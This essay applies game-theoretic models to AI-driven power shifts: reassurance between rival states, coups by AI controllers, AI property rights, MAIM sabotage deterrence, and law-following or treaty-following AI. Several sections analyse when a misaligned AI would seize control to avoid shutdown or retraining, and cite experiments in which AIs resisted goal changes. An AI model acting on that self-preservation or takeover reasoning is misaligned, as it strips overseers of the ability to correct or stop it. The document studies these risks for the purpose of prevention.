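Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They say a rival might start a war if it thought AI would make such a threat possible, but they don't claim that AI will do so.

In the basic model, state A is about to gain a decisive advantage. A is either restrained, and would gain nothing by dominating state B, or aggressive, and would gain a great deal. A knows which, but B doesn't. A first accepts some loss to signal restraint. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would harm both. If B doesn't, A gets its advantage and chooses whether to dominate B.

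This A differs from Fearon's rising state, which always takes the best terms it can get. B would have no reason to fight if it could be sure that A was restrained, but an aggressive A would also like B to believe that. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that A might accept to show that it is restrained.

| Kind of cost | When A pays it | Can it keep the peace? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it dominates B | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as an aggressive A's gain |
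| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible | At once, with a refund if it holds back | Yes, on the same condition as tied hands |

A can't prove its good faith by spending money, because an aggressive A has more to gain from B's patience than a restrained A does. An aggressive A would therefore pay any sum that a restrained A would pay to avoid a war, and would then dominate B anyway, since the payment doesn't limit what A can do later.

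A penalty for domination changes that choice. Suppose the two states have been sharing the stock equally and A could take everything without a fight. A would gain 5, so the penalty must be at least 5, which is half the stock. A penalty that large would hold back even an aggressive A, so B would not need to know which kind of A it faced.

A's willingness to accept a penalty would reveal its motives to B only if an aggressive A would prefer an early war to having an advantage it couldn't use, perhaps because it feared that B would catch up. An aggressive A would then refuse to bind itself, and the refusal would show B that it was aggressive.

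These results assume that A's motives don't change. Patell and Guest think they might, because new leaders take office and great power may corrupt leaders. If a restrained A could turn aggressive and the penalty were too small to stop it, B would keep the peace only if the probability of A turning aggressive was no more than B's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. In the example, a war now would reduce B's prospects from 5 to 3, a loss of 2. If A took everything from next year, B would lose 4.5. B would therefore keep the peace only if it put the chance of A turning aggressive at 44 per cent or less. If losing its independence or its religion would be as bad for B as losing 20, the limit would fall to 10 per cent.

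Doubt about the technology makes B more willing to wait. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 70 per cent chance that A would get it if it were. The risk that A gets a decisive advantage is then 42 per cent. If B would fight only when that risk exceeded 44 per cent, it would wait, even if it was sure that A would use the advantage. This kind of uncertainty is the basis for much of Patell and Guest's hope. A would only have to keep B's fear below the level at which B would fight.

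The largest obstacle is finding someone to impose the penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other states might have no way to punish a country that no longer needed them. A could place assets with another country and forfeit them if it attacked, but a state made very rich by AI might not miss them, and a dominant one might take them back by force. For the penalty to work, someone must still be able to hurt A by at least as much as A would gain by attacking. Toleration rested on the same condition before the advantage, except that the harm can now come from a third party.

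The promise Patell and Guest consider, that A will not threaten B's survival, is also narrower than the one B needs in Fearon's model. A could keep that promise and still demand nine-tenths of everything. In the running example, B attacks because it expects poor terms, even though it expects to survive.

Patell and Guest suggest that a temporary lead would make reassurance easier, because A would have to keep its promise only until B caught up. B would then have less to fear, but Powell's argument implies that a leader about to lose its advantage also has more reason to break its promise. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly B can catch up and how much A fears what B will do then.

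### The balance inside the leading country

So far A has been a single party, but only a few people may control its most powerful AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overpower China's armed forces could also overpower everyone else in the United States. Its controllers might be a company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment. Americans might then lose their democracy as a result of winning a race they had entered to defend it. A race increases this risk because developers have to work fast and in secret, so the public and its representatives have little chance to decide how to control the system.

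Minorities in the leading country would then be in the same position as its foreign rivals. A promise to those rivals would also be less reliable, since the government that made it might not keep control of the system.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states have more to gain from mutual restraint than from winning. In their illustration, each of two states gets 10 if both refrain from building superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state then prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. On these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. (Racing brings 2 or 1, and holding back brings 10 or nothing.)

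The figures are based on the assumption that whoever decides for a state counts the loss of its democracy as a loss, but the people who expect to control the system may not. Powell describes a similar problem with war, where the faction in power may gain by fighting even though its country loses. Suppose peace gives a country 0.5 of the stock. It would win a war with probability 0.6, but the war would destroy a fifth of the stock, so fighting is worth only 0.48 to the country. The ruling faction gets four-fifths of the country's share while in office and one-fifth when out of it. Its chance of staying in office is 50 per cent in peacetime and 90 per cent after a victory. The faction can expect 0.25 from peace and about 0.36 from war. The leaders of an AI project might make a similar calculation if success would keep them in power.

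Other powerful people in the country have reason to stop the project's leaders. A general, a senator or the head of a rival company who expects to be powerless after the project succeeds faces the same choice as B, but has much better options than war. Congress can cut off the project's funding or demand a share of control over the project, and courts can enforce those decisions while officials still obey court orders. A commitment problem is therefore easier to manage inside a working constitutional state than between states, if people act early. Once the project's leaders can ignore Congress, it will be too late to stop them by these peaceful means.

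### Would abundance remove the motive?

AI might also make people so rich that nobody would bother to fight over what others have. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset gave an early version of this idea in 1960, when he wrote that people in a wealthy country can more easily accept that it doesn't much matter which side governs (quoted in SSRC's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution*). Przeworski (2004) argues in *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy* that people in rich democracies have too much at stake to risk a struggle for dictatorship. By 1999, thirty-five democracies had together spent about 1,000 years above the income at which Argentina's democracy fell in 1976, and none had collapsed.

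Abundance could avert a preventive war if the weaker side expected to share in it. Patell and Guest make the related point that a rival would also benefit if American AI cured diseases. Suppose AI will triple the stock starting next year, and a war now would prevent that. A tenth of the larger stock is 0.30 a year, so waiting is worth 3.7 to B, more than the 3 it expects from fighting. But B has to believe that A will leave it that tenth. If A's advantage is complete, B can't count on any share, however large the stock becomes.

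The argument that A would not take the rest after the shift assumes that extra income is worth much less to people who are already rich. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, point out that without this assumption a dictator has more to gain in a rich country. Przeworski (2005) concludes that wealth alone makes democracy stable, but Traversa (2015), in *Income and the stability of democracy*, finds that one contentious assumption in Przeworski's model is enough to produce that result. The result no longer holds when Traversa removes the assumption or changes it slightly.

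Even if extra money quickly loses value as people get richer, the strong will leave other people's property alone only if they would gain less than they would lose by taking it. In the earlier example, doubling a rich man's income added 5 points to his well-being and losing the protection of elections took away 10, so he preferred democracy. If he had a decisive advantage, he would no longer need elections to protect him from a dictator, because he would be the dictator. If the remaining risk to him is worth only 1 point, he gains by seizing power. If he were ten times richer, doubling his income might add only half a point, and he would leave other people's money alone. But if better weapons then reduced his risk to a tenth of a point, he would take it. Abundance protects the weak in this example only if the value of their property to the strong falls faster than the risk of seizing it.

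Wealth also gives an established ruler little reason to share power. Przeworski notes that dictatorship survived in Singapore when income there was $18,300 a head, about three times the level at which democracies seemed safe. Boix and Stokes disagree about the general pattern. Using data from the mid-nineteenth century onwards, they find that growth did make dictatorships more likely to become democracies, especially in the earlier period in western Europe. In their model, however, a dictator who refuses to hold elections has to worry that his opponents may fight, and a ruler with a decisive advantage would not.

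When a ruler has very little to gain or lose by suppressing others, even a slight preference can decide the outcome. A ruler with a little goodwill could let everyone else live comfortably and hardly miss the resources this took, but one with a little contempt for some group could get rid of it just as easily.

Status is harder to share than income. If a group wants to rank above its neighbours, making everybody richer doesn't satisfy it, because its neighbours get richer too. A dominant group might even see a minority's new wealth as a threat to its position.

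A ruler who persecutes heretics to end their heresy rather than to take their money may become more dangerous as he gets richer, because he has fewer other uses for the money that persecution costs him. If suppressing a sect costs 5 a year, a ruler with an income of 10 gives up half of it, while a ruler with an income of 1,000 gives up half of one per cent. When Louis XIV drove out Protestants, he lost the taxes that many of them had been paying. A richer king would have needed those taxes less, and a king with machines to do the Protestants' work would also have needed their labour less.

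## What if the stronger party is the AI itself?

A king whose machines obey him still decides whom to persecute. Some writers expect later AI systems to pursue their own aims and outgrow human control. Humanity as a whole would then be in the position of Hume's imagined weak creatures, who keep their possessions only by the stronger party's permission. Those who think people could still live safely in that position mostly appeal to the AIs' interests rather than their kindness. They argue that AIs would gain more from trading with people, or from keeping one law for everybody, than from attacking.

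### Law before values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should judge future robots as they would judge a country to move to. An emigrant wants work, cheap goods and safety from robbers, and doesn't much care about the neighbours' values. While robots are about as capable as humans, the two can trade and settle disputes under a law that both accept. Once robots are far more capable, humans will be like people who retire abroad, with few skills to sell and a great need for secure savings.

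In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson applies similar reasoning to descendants with much richer neighbours. Interest rates have long been high, and typical wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings could support many people if their property stayed secure. He expects robots to need law to keep the peace among themselves and wants humans to live under the same law.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, points out that an AI that wanted people to get what they want would in principle be far better for them than a trading partner. Hanson's preference for law therefore makes most sense if law is easier to secure than such values. One reader of his original post doubted that it is, asking why engineers who can make robots obey the law wouldn't give them other values as well.

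### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, turn the case for trade into a formal model. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most paid work and carry out long plans. They assume that it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that it might win or lose a conflict with humanity.

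Under present law, the company that owns such a system may delete or retrain it. If the system's goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner has good reason to replace it. The system then has a reason to disable its owner and any government that would help the owner. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
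|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have had 3,000 in peace. Lewis's two sects could keep a truce because neither could win by surprise, but here a side that attacks by surprise gets everything left after the attack.

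A legal right not to be deleted might not change this. In one version of the model, humans may still make AIs work for them but must treat them less badly. Obedient AIs then get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs prefer this to a war, which would bring them 1,000, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could no longer give AIs the necessary 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 themselves. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans would keep such a promise, because humans would lose whatever AIs gained from it.

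Because trade can make both sides richer, Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy humanity, because no court would be left after a breach. But a court can enforce a small exchange, such as one of computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and they can keep trading until one of them attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

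Salib and Goldstein ignore that later income is usually worth less than income today, and say that allowing for this would generally just mean more exchanges. That is true only if the exchanges happen quickly enough. At the discount used for the coin toss, all future income is worth ten times one year's income. For trade to be worth more than attacking, it would have to bring each side more than 500 a year, which takes 167 exchanges a year. With only 100 a year, trade that lasted forever would be worth 3,000, which is still less than attacking.

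Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Each side would rather trade, but only if the other will too. Suppose each must choose at the start between trading permanently and attacking. If trade is worth 10,000, a side should trade if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. If trade is worth only 5,001, it has to be about 99.9 per cent sure. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant rights early, before AIs can threaten anyone. Humans could take everything a weak AI produces, so giving up some of it would be a credible sign that they mean to keep trading.

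### When humans have little left to offer

Trade protects people only while they have something to sell or some way to hurt an attacker, as Salib and Goldstein accept. If an AI could overpower humanity with almost no effort or losses and needed nothing from people, they write, "We are dead either way." But they argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point, because people can be worth hiring even when they are worse than the AI at every job.

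They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage because she gives up less than Alice by doing the job, even though she is slower.

Alice is short of time, but an AI can copy itself and work in parallel. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be short of computer chips or energy instead, and human survival could depend on which one it lacks. Humans don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI that lacked chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its own computing for more valuable work. An AI that lacked energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve, since they need energy too.

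Comparative advantage explains why trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but it doesn't show that trading is better than robbing them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post about Hanson's argument, begins with a simple version of the calculation, in which a powerful creature would take people's property if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything those people could produce with it. Suppose a town's land and power plants would earn an AI 50 a year, while the townspeople's work is worth 20 a year to it. The AI gains by taking the town if doing so costs less than 30 a year.

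Trade seems to make human groups more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less interfaith conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies could all hurt each other, and trade has failed to protect groups that lacked that power. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could confiscate their wealth. This damaged the whole country's commerce, but the inquisitors kept the money while others bore much of the loss.

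Humans could also keep some way to make an attack harmful to the AIs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs much more than people. Even an unreliable off switch would help, because an AI would have to allow for the chance that it would work. In the two-group model, suppose humans have a 1 per cent chance of winning a war and could destroy 0.10 of the stock, and war would cost the AIs another 0.10 in lost trade. Humans can safely hold 0.21 of the stock. If their work becomes worthless, that falls to 0.11, and if the AIs also learn to disable the emergency system, it falls to 0.01.

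Salib and Goldstein would use law to slow this decline. The law could require AIs to keep records for regulators, and forbid them to buy weapons or political influence or to improve themselves without human oversight. Property would make these rules easier to enforce, because an AI that broke them could lose what it owned, but only if somebody were still able to take it away.

The peaceful equilibrium also requires that trade have no known end. If everyone expected human work to become worthless in a particular year, an AI might plan to attack when little trade was left, and humans would have reason to attack first. This is the commitment problem that makes a declining state fight a rising one.

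### Would AIs protect property for their own sake?

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview by Filan (2026), Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, says he thinks humans could keep their property even if nobody needed their work. He gives the example of Alaska, whose property he puts at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could change the Constitution and divide up that property, and Alaskans couldn't win a war against them. Assadi's explanation for why they don't is that everyone else would start to worry that they could be next, and would have less reason to work and invest.

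He expects AIs to reason similarly. Newer systems will eventually make today's best AI obsolete, and that AI will then want to keep what it has earned. A rule that lets useful agents rob useless ones would threaten every AI that expects to become useless.

Assadi cites Russia after 1917 as evidence of what expropriation does. The Bolsheviks seized most land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole fall. And the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the country needed, whereas the humans in Assadi's argument produce nothing.

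Filan suggests that AIs could agree to dispossess owners who do no useful work and leave everyone else alone. Assadi answers that the weakest AIs would expect to be dispossessed next. Filan then says that AIs may be easier to upgrade than humans, since engineers can record how they trained a system and inspect its workings. An AI that expected endless upgrades would have less to fear from a rule that dispossessed the useless. Assadi replies that it might be possible to upgrade humans too.

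*Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to break it has to recruit a majority without being reported, and the recruits have to worry that a later majority will rob them. This doesn't depend on human feelings, so it could work among AIs. It fails if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined. It could also fail if there is an obvious line between humans and AIs, because AIs could then treat robbing humans as a special case and expect the robbing to stop there. In Weingast's model, too, a group has no selfish reason to defend its neighbour if it never expects to be robbed itself.

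To blur the line between humans and AIs, the post recommends many kinds of robots and human–machine mixtures, all under the same laws. That advice conflicts with part of Salib and Goldstein's plan, which would deny AIs the rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement and place special duties on them. These rules might keep AIs weaker for longer, but they would also make humans and AIs separate legal classes. If AIs later became strong enough to rewrite the law, they could use that existing distinction to set different rules for humans.

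The two hopeful arguments also work best under different conditions. Salib and Goldstein think the first AGI might act as a single party even if there were millions of copies of it, which suits their two-player model. Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs that differ in strength and fear one another.

### When would an AI choose to fight?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a condition for peace between one AGI and the human authorities. In each period, the AGI earns a reward of 1 if it is running, and humans shut it down with probability p. It can instead seize control, which permanently removes the risk of shutdown but brings no reward in that period and a penalty of C. The AGI values the next period's reward at γ times this period's. Staying peaceful is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and taking over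 is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C.

Peace can be an equilibrium only if taking over is worth less to the AGI than staying peaceful. Otherwise humans who understand the AGI's incentives will try to shut it down first, and the AGI, expecting this, will fight. If γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, peace is worth 50.25 to the AGI and a takeover is worth 99 − C, where C is what the AGI loses by taking over. The AGI then fights unless C is at least 48.75, nearly half of what it would gain afterwards.

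This bleak result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, there is only one AGI and one human authority, and each knows the other's incentives. A takeover always succeeds and reduces the AGI's reward by a fixed amount. The AGI also earns as much without humans as with them, so it loses nothing when trade ends. If losing human help would instead halve its reward, a takeover would be worth only 49.5 even without the fixed reduction, and the AGI would keep the peace. The same is true if a takeover without that reduction would succeed only half the time and failure would leave the AGI with nothing.

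The fixed risk of shutdown is even more important. In the peaceful outcome humans trust the AGI, yet the formula still includes a 1% chance each period that they shut it down. If trust reduced that risk to zero, peace would be worth 100 and a takeover at most 99, so the AGI would have no reason to fight. But humans would find it hard to promise never to use the switch, because a later government could change its mind. Such a promise would also remove their protection against an AGI they had misjudged.

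Saklakov puts more hope in alignment, which means giving an AGI aims that make it unwilling to harm or disobey humans. The model represents this unwillingness as an enormous loss to the AGI from fighting, so peace follows from the assumption. In practice, humans would also have to know that the AGI had such aims. Saklakov warns that checking this may be computationally infeasible for a complex system.

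### How AIs differ from human rivals

Hobbes thought people were nearly equal because even the strongest person could be killed. An AI with copies on computers around the world would survive the destruction of any one copy. Its copies might also plan an attack without the mistrust that makes human conspiracies fragile, since they would share aims and would not need to recruit strangers. Salib and Goldstein want to deny AIs a right to copy themselves freely because a large, united population of copies could remove the incentives that keep the peace.

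Another difference is that an AI's makers partly choose its aims. One old argument for toleration is that force cannot produce sincere belief, but engineers may be able to retrain an AI until it really does want something else. So while humans are still the stronger side, they can try to give AIs a reason to show restraint later, a chance French Protestants never had with Louis XIV. But in Salib and Goldstein's model, retraining is one of the things AIs fight to prevent. Salib and Goldstein also cite experiments in which existing AIs resisted attempts to change their goals.

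Humans and AIs also haven't lived together long enough for the sympathy Hume described to have grown between them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that compassion and conformity may help stop human majorities from robbing the powerless, but it doesn't assume AIs would have as much of either. AIs that learn from human writing might pick up some concern for people.

Even real sympathy may give the weak little protection. As Salib and Goldstein observe, many animals can suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common, and many consumers would pay little to prevent the suffering it causes. If humans had nothing left to offer AIs or threaten them with, they would need AIs to care about them much more than most people care about farm animals.

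## Could restraint last without balanced power?

In the two-group model, the share of the stock that B can safely hold equals B's chance of winning a fight plus what A would lose by fighting. Against a dominant A, that share is just 0.10, so an equal split is safe only if something adds another 0.40 to that sum.

Some proposals would stop anyone from becoming dominant, so that B keeps a real chance of winning or can still do A serious harm. Others would bind A while B is still strong, so that a later attack would fail or bring a penalty. A might also not want to attack. If A would mind wronging B as much as losing 0.40 of the stock, it gains nothing by suppressing B, however easy that would be.

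### Dividing control of AI within a country

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that AI companies share their strongest systems with several independent groups, and that the executive and the legislature both employ people able to inspect leading projects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also proposes spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries.

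Buying from several suppliers can make a coup harder or easier. Suppose an army buys machines from three suppliers, and a would-be ruler has an independent 50 per cent chance of corrupting each supplier's machines. If he needs all three, his chance of success is 12.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent with a single supplier. But if one supplier's machines are enough and the others stay idle, his chance rises to 87.5 per cent. Since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, the rule about how much of the force any one person may direct matters at least as much as the number of suppliers.

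These figures also depend on each supplier's machines resisting or obeying independently of the others. If a law made all three suppliers obey the president, or all three had copied the same flaw, his chance would return to 50 per cent.

Sharing the strongest AI systems among several organisations balances power among them. This resembles a limited-access order, where each member of the ruling coalition is safe because the others need or fear it. The public benefits only if some of the organisations depend on the public, as an elected legislature does.

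Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, though one leader alone couldn't remove all of them. It wants people to agree on the safeguards now, while even the powerful don't know who will end up in control, so each has reason to want protection from the others. In Przeworski's account, parties accept elections under similar uncertainty. The uncertainty shrinks as one project pulls ahead, which is partly why MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power have to come before AI starts to speed up research dramatically.

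### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence between states called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects and sabotages any that might let one state dominate the others. Sabotage could start with hacking and, if that failed, end with missile strikes on data centres. The clearest trigger would be a project that had handed AI research entirely to AI systems, because that might quickly turn a small lead into a decisive one.

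Hendrycks and colleagues cite a precedent for deliberately staying vulnerable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could attack without fearing retaliation. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States, by then much stronger than Russia, withdrew.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is limited because a state that has lost an AI race cannot retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two cases formally. Suppose a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π, and a failed one brings destruction D on the attacker. Ignoring the expense of preparing it, the strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least (1 − π)D/π. This minimum equals D when the chance of success is one in two, and 9D when it is one in ten. The winner of an AI race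 does not risk this destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference and say that MAIM relies on stopping a project early.

In the model, MAIM prevents the power shift and gives the weaker side a less damaging option than war. When A was about to gain a decisive advantage, B expected 3 from fighting at once and at most 1.9 from waiting. Suppose B can instead attempt sabotage, which lowers its payoff by 0.5 whether or not it works. If the sabotage works, the two sides keep sharing equally, which is worth 5 to each. If it fails, B gets at most 1.9. B prefers sabotage to war if it expects the sabotage to work more than about 52 per cent of the time.

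Deterring A requires sabotage to succeed much more often. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose rivals sabotage it, so it may risk sabotage and continue. Suppose A gives up 0.5 once to attempt the project and, if it succeeds, receives 0.90 a year from next year instead of 0.50. A gains by trying if it has more than a 14 per cent chance of getting past the saboteurs, so they would have to succeed at least 86 per cent of the time to deter it.

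Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. If protection doubled the project's cost to 1, a sabotage success rate of 72 per cent would be enough to deter A. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. The paper predicts that deterrence will slow AI development rather than stop it permanently.

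States would also need to know what their rivals were doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that they could easily be wrong. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is harder to detect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than comparable American models. A state might miss such a breakthrough, or mistake a stockpile of chips for a breakthrough and attack a harmless project. Spying could also speed up the race, because spies could steal what they found.

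Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but MAIM still needs good information to work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the proposal depends on there being some stage of AI progress that rivals can detect and stop in time to prevent the development of smarter-than-human systems. Its author, David Abecassis, also fears that automated AI research might advance within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this taking months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier warning sign if it proved faster.

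Even if MAIM worked, it would protect states from one another but do little for the people inside them. Two governments could deter each other for decades while each ruled its own people with machines. The Peace of Augsburg had a similar limit. Catholic and Lutheran princes let each other choose the religion of their own lands, and a subject who disagreed with his prince's choice had to conform or leave.

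### Agreements that machines would enforce

A stronger party breaks an agreement by ordering its forces to act. If those forces are machines, the two sides might agree beforehand on which orders the machines will refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this kind of AI "commitment technology". Two countries could sign a treaty that limits both their automated armies in ways each side can check, and could also have a third party's machines, or "treaty bots", enforce it. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow a state's instructions unless that would breach a chosen treaty. Such machines might let a rising state make the binding promise that would spare it a preventive war.

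The machines wouldn't have to refuse every order to attack, but whoever gave the order would have to lose something when they refused. Suppose A and B share the stock equally, and A would have 0.90 of it if its machines obeyed an order to attack. If A loses nothing when they refuse, it may as well give the order and repeat it after every software update. If A loses 0.10 with each refusal, perhaps because allies desert it or a court removes the official responsible, it gains nothing on average by trying as long as the machines refuse at least 80 per cent of the time. If A loses 0.40, they need to refuse only half the time. So even this technology relies on someone who would find out about the order and could still penalise A for it.

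B would also have to know that the machines would refuse. Patell and Guest divide this into two claims, that the systems B knows about won't help A attack and that A has no others. Both are hard to check. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. To rule out hidden systems, B might have to track much of the computing power in A's territory.

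A system that kept its promise could still do damage indirectly. It might refuse to attack but invent something that an obedient machine could use as a weapon, or help design a successor with no such limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass its limits on to the next. This would be very hard, and it would make mistakes in those limits harder to correct.

A might refuse to let B's inspectors into its laboratories because they could copy its work. AI inspectors could reduce that danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could exchange secrets, report only the deal they reached, and forget the rest. An AI inspector could similarly report only whether A had complied. Both sides would still have to trust whoever built the inspector.

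Some of Patell and Guest's other ideas don't rely on machines to judge orders correctly. A could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if A attacked B. A would then have to seize the chips and defeat B at the same time. But losing the chips abroad would matter little once A had enough at home.

Another idea, from the engineer Eric Drexler, is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent anyone from launching them without authorisation. But those locks enforce the chain of command. To protect B, A's weapons would have to stay locked even if A's most senior commander ordered an unprovoked attack.

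The agreement might be a bad one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machines could keep enforcing an agreement after both sides regret it, and they list commitment technology among the ways AI could lock in a society's values. People who took no part in an agreement could suffer from it even more than the parties to it.

In March 1861, for example, the US Congress tried to reassure slaveholding states that feared the North's growing power. It passed a constitutional amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it, and the Civil War soon made it irrelevant. Machines that faithfully enforced such a promise would have kept the peace by protecting slaveholders from a stronger North, but they would also have kept people enslaved.

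Allowing the agreement to be changed doesn't fully solve this problem. If A can change it alone, it doesn't bind A. If every change needs B's consent, B can block changes that would help people neither side represents, as the slaveholders would have done. An expiry date would limit the harm from a bad agreement, but a defenceless B would lose its protection on a known date.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

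A country can also design its government's AI agents to refuse some orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. In a Lawfare article, they argue that agents in high-stakes government work should refuse to break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which O'Keefe describes on a Lawfare podcast as perfectly loyal agents willing to break the law for the person they serve.

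In the model, law-following machines lower a coup leader's chance of winning and raise his losses, as reluctant soldiers and officials used to do, because some of his orders fail and some of his offices stop working. Citizens can then safely hold more, even if no human is in a position to refuse his orders.

Such machines offer less protection against a ruler who can change the law. Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes with another edict, and southern states disenfranchised Black voters largely through new constitutions. Machines that followed those laws would have helped enforce them. Requiring the machines to put constitutional rights above ordinary law would help only while someone independent of the ruler decided what the constitution meant.

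Laws written for human forces may also fail to cover machines. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 bill that would have required US presidents to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An attack by machines that ended within an hour might meet neither part of the definition.

The AI company Anthropic has tried to hold its model Claude to a standard beyond legality. In January 2026 it published a "constitution" that describes how it wants Claude to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that the document tells Claude not to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even at Anthropic's own request. The document compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. A model that followed this instruction might refuse to help a ruler seize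 power even if he had first made the takeover legal.

But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models. The company told *Time* that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same document. Abiri objects that this leaves out the setting where refusal matters most.

Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the company shouldn't make it hard to amend yet, because it is an early draft on very difficult questions. That is sensible, but it means the document records Anthropic's present intentions and can't bind the company later. When it announced the constitution, Anthropic said that Claude should generally put appropriate human oversight ahead of its other aims, because Claude's values may be flawed. If a model refuses an order, engineers can retrain it, an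 option that a government or company doesn't have with a soldier.

Abiri's deeper complaint is that Anthropic alone decides what counts as legitimate. In 2023 the company helped run an experiment in which about a thousand Americans proposed principles for an AI model, and only about half of what they produced overlapped with the company's own list. If machines replace soldiers, who can refuse orders, somebody has to choose which orders the machines will refuse. A company that made this choice for a whole army would have considerable political power.

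### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, which supplied the model, refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never publicly given to an American company, and Anthropic sued.

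As Abiri notes, Claude's constitution played no part in this, because the limits were terms of a contract. Those limits did not keep Claude out of the war when the United States attacked Iran soon afterwards. Despite a government-wide ban, the military still used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets, because it had built Claude too deeply into its classified systems to remove it at once.

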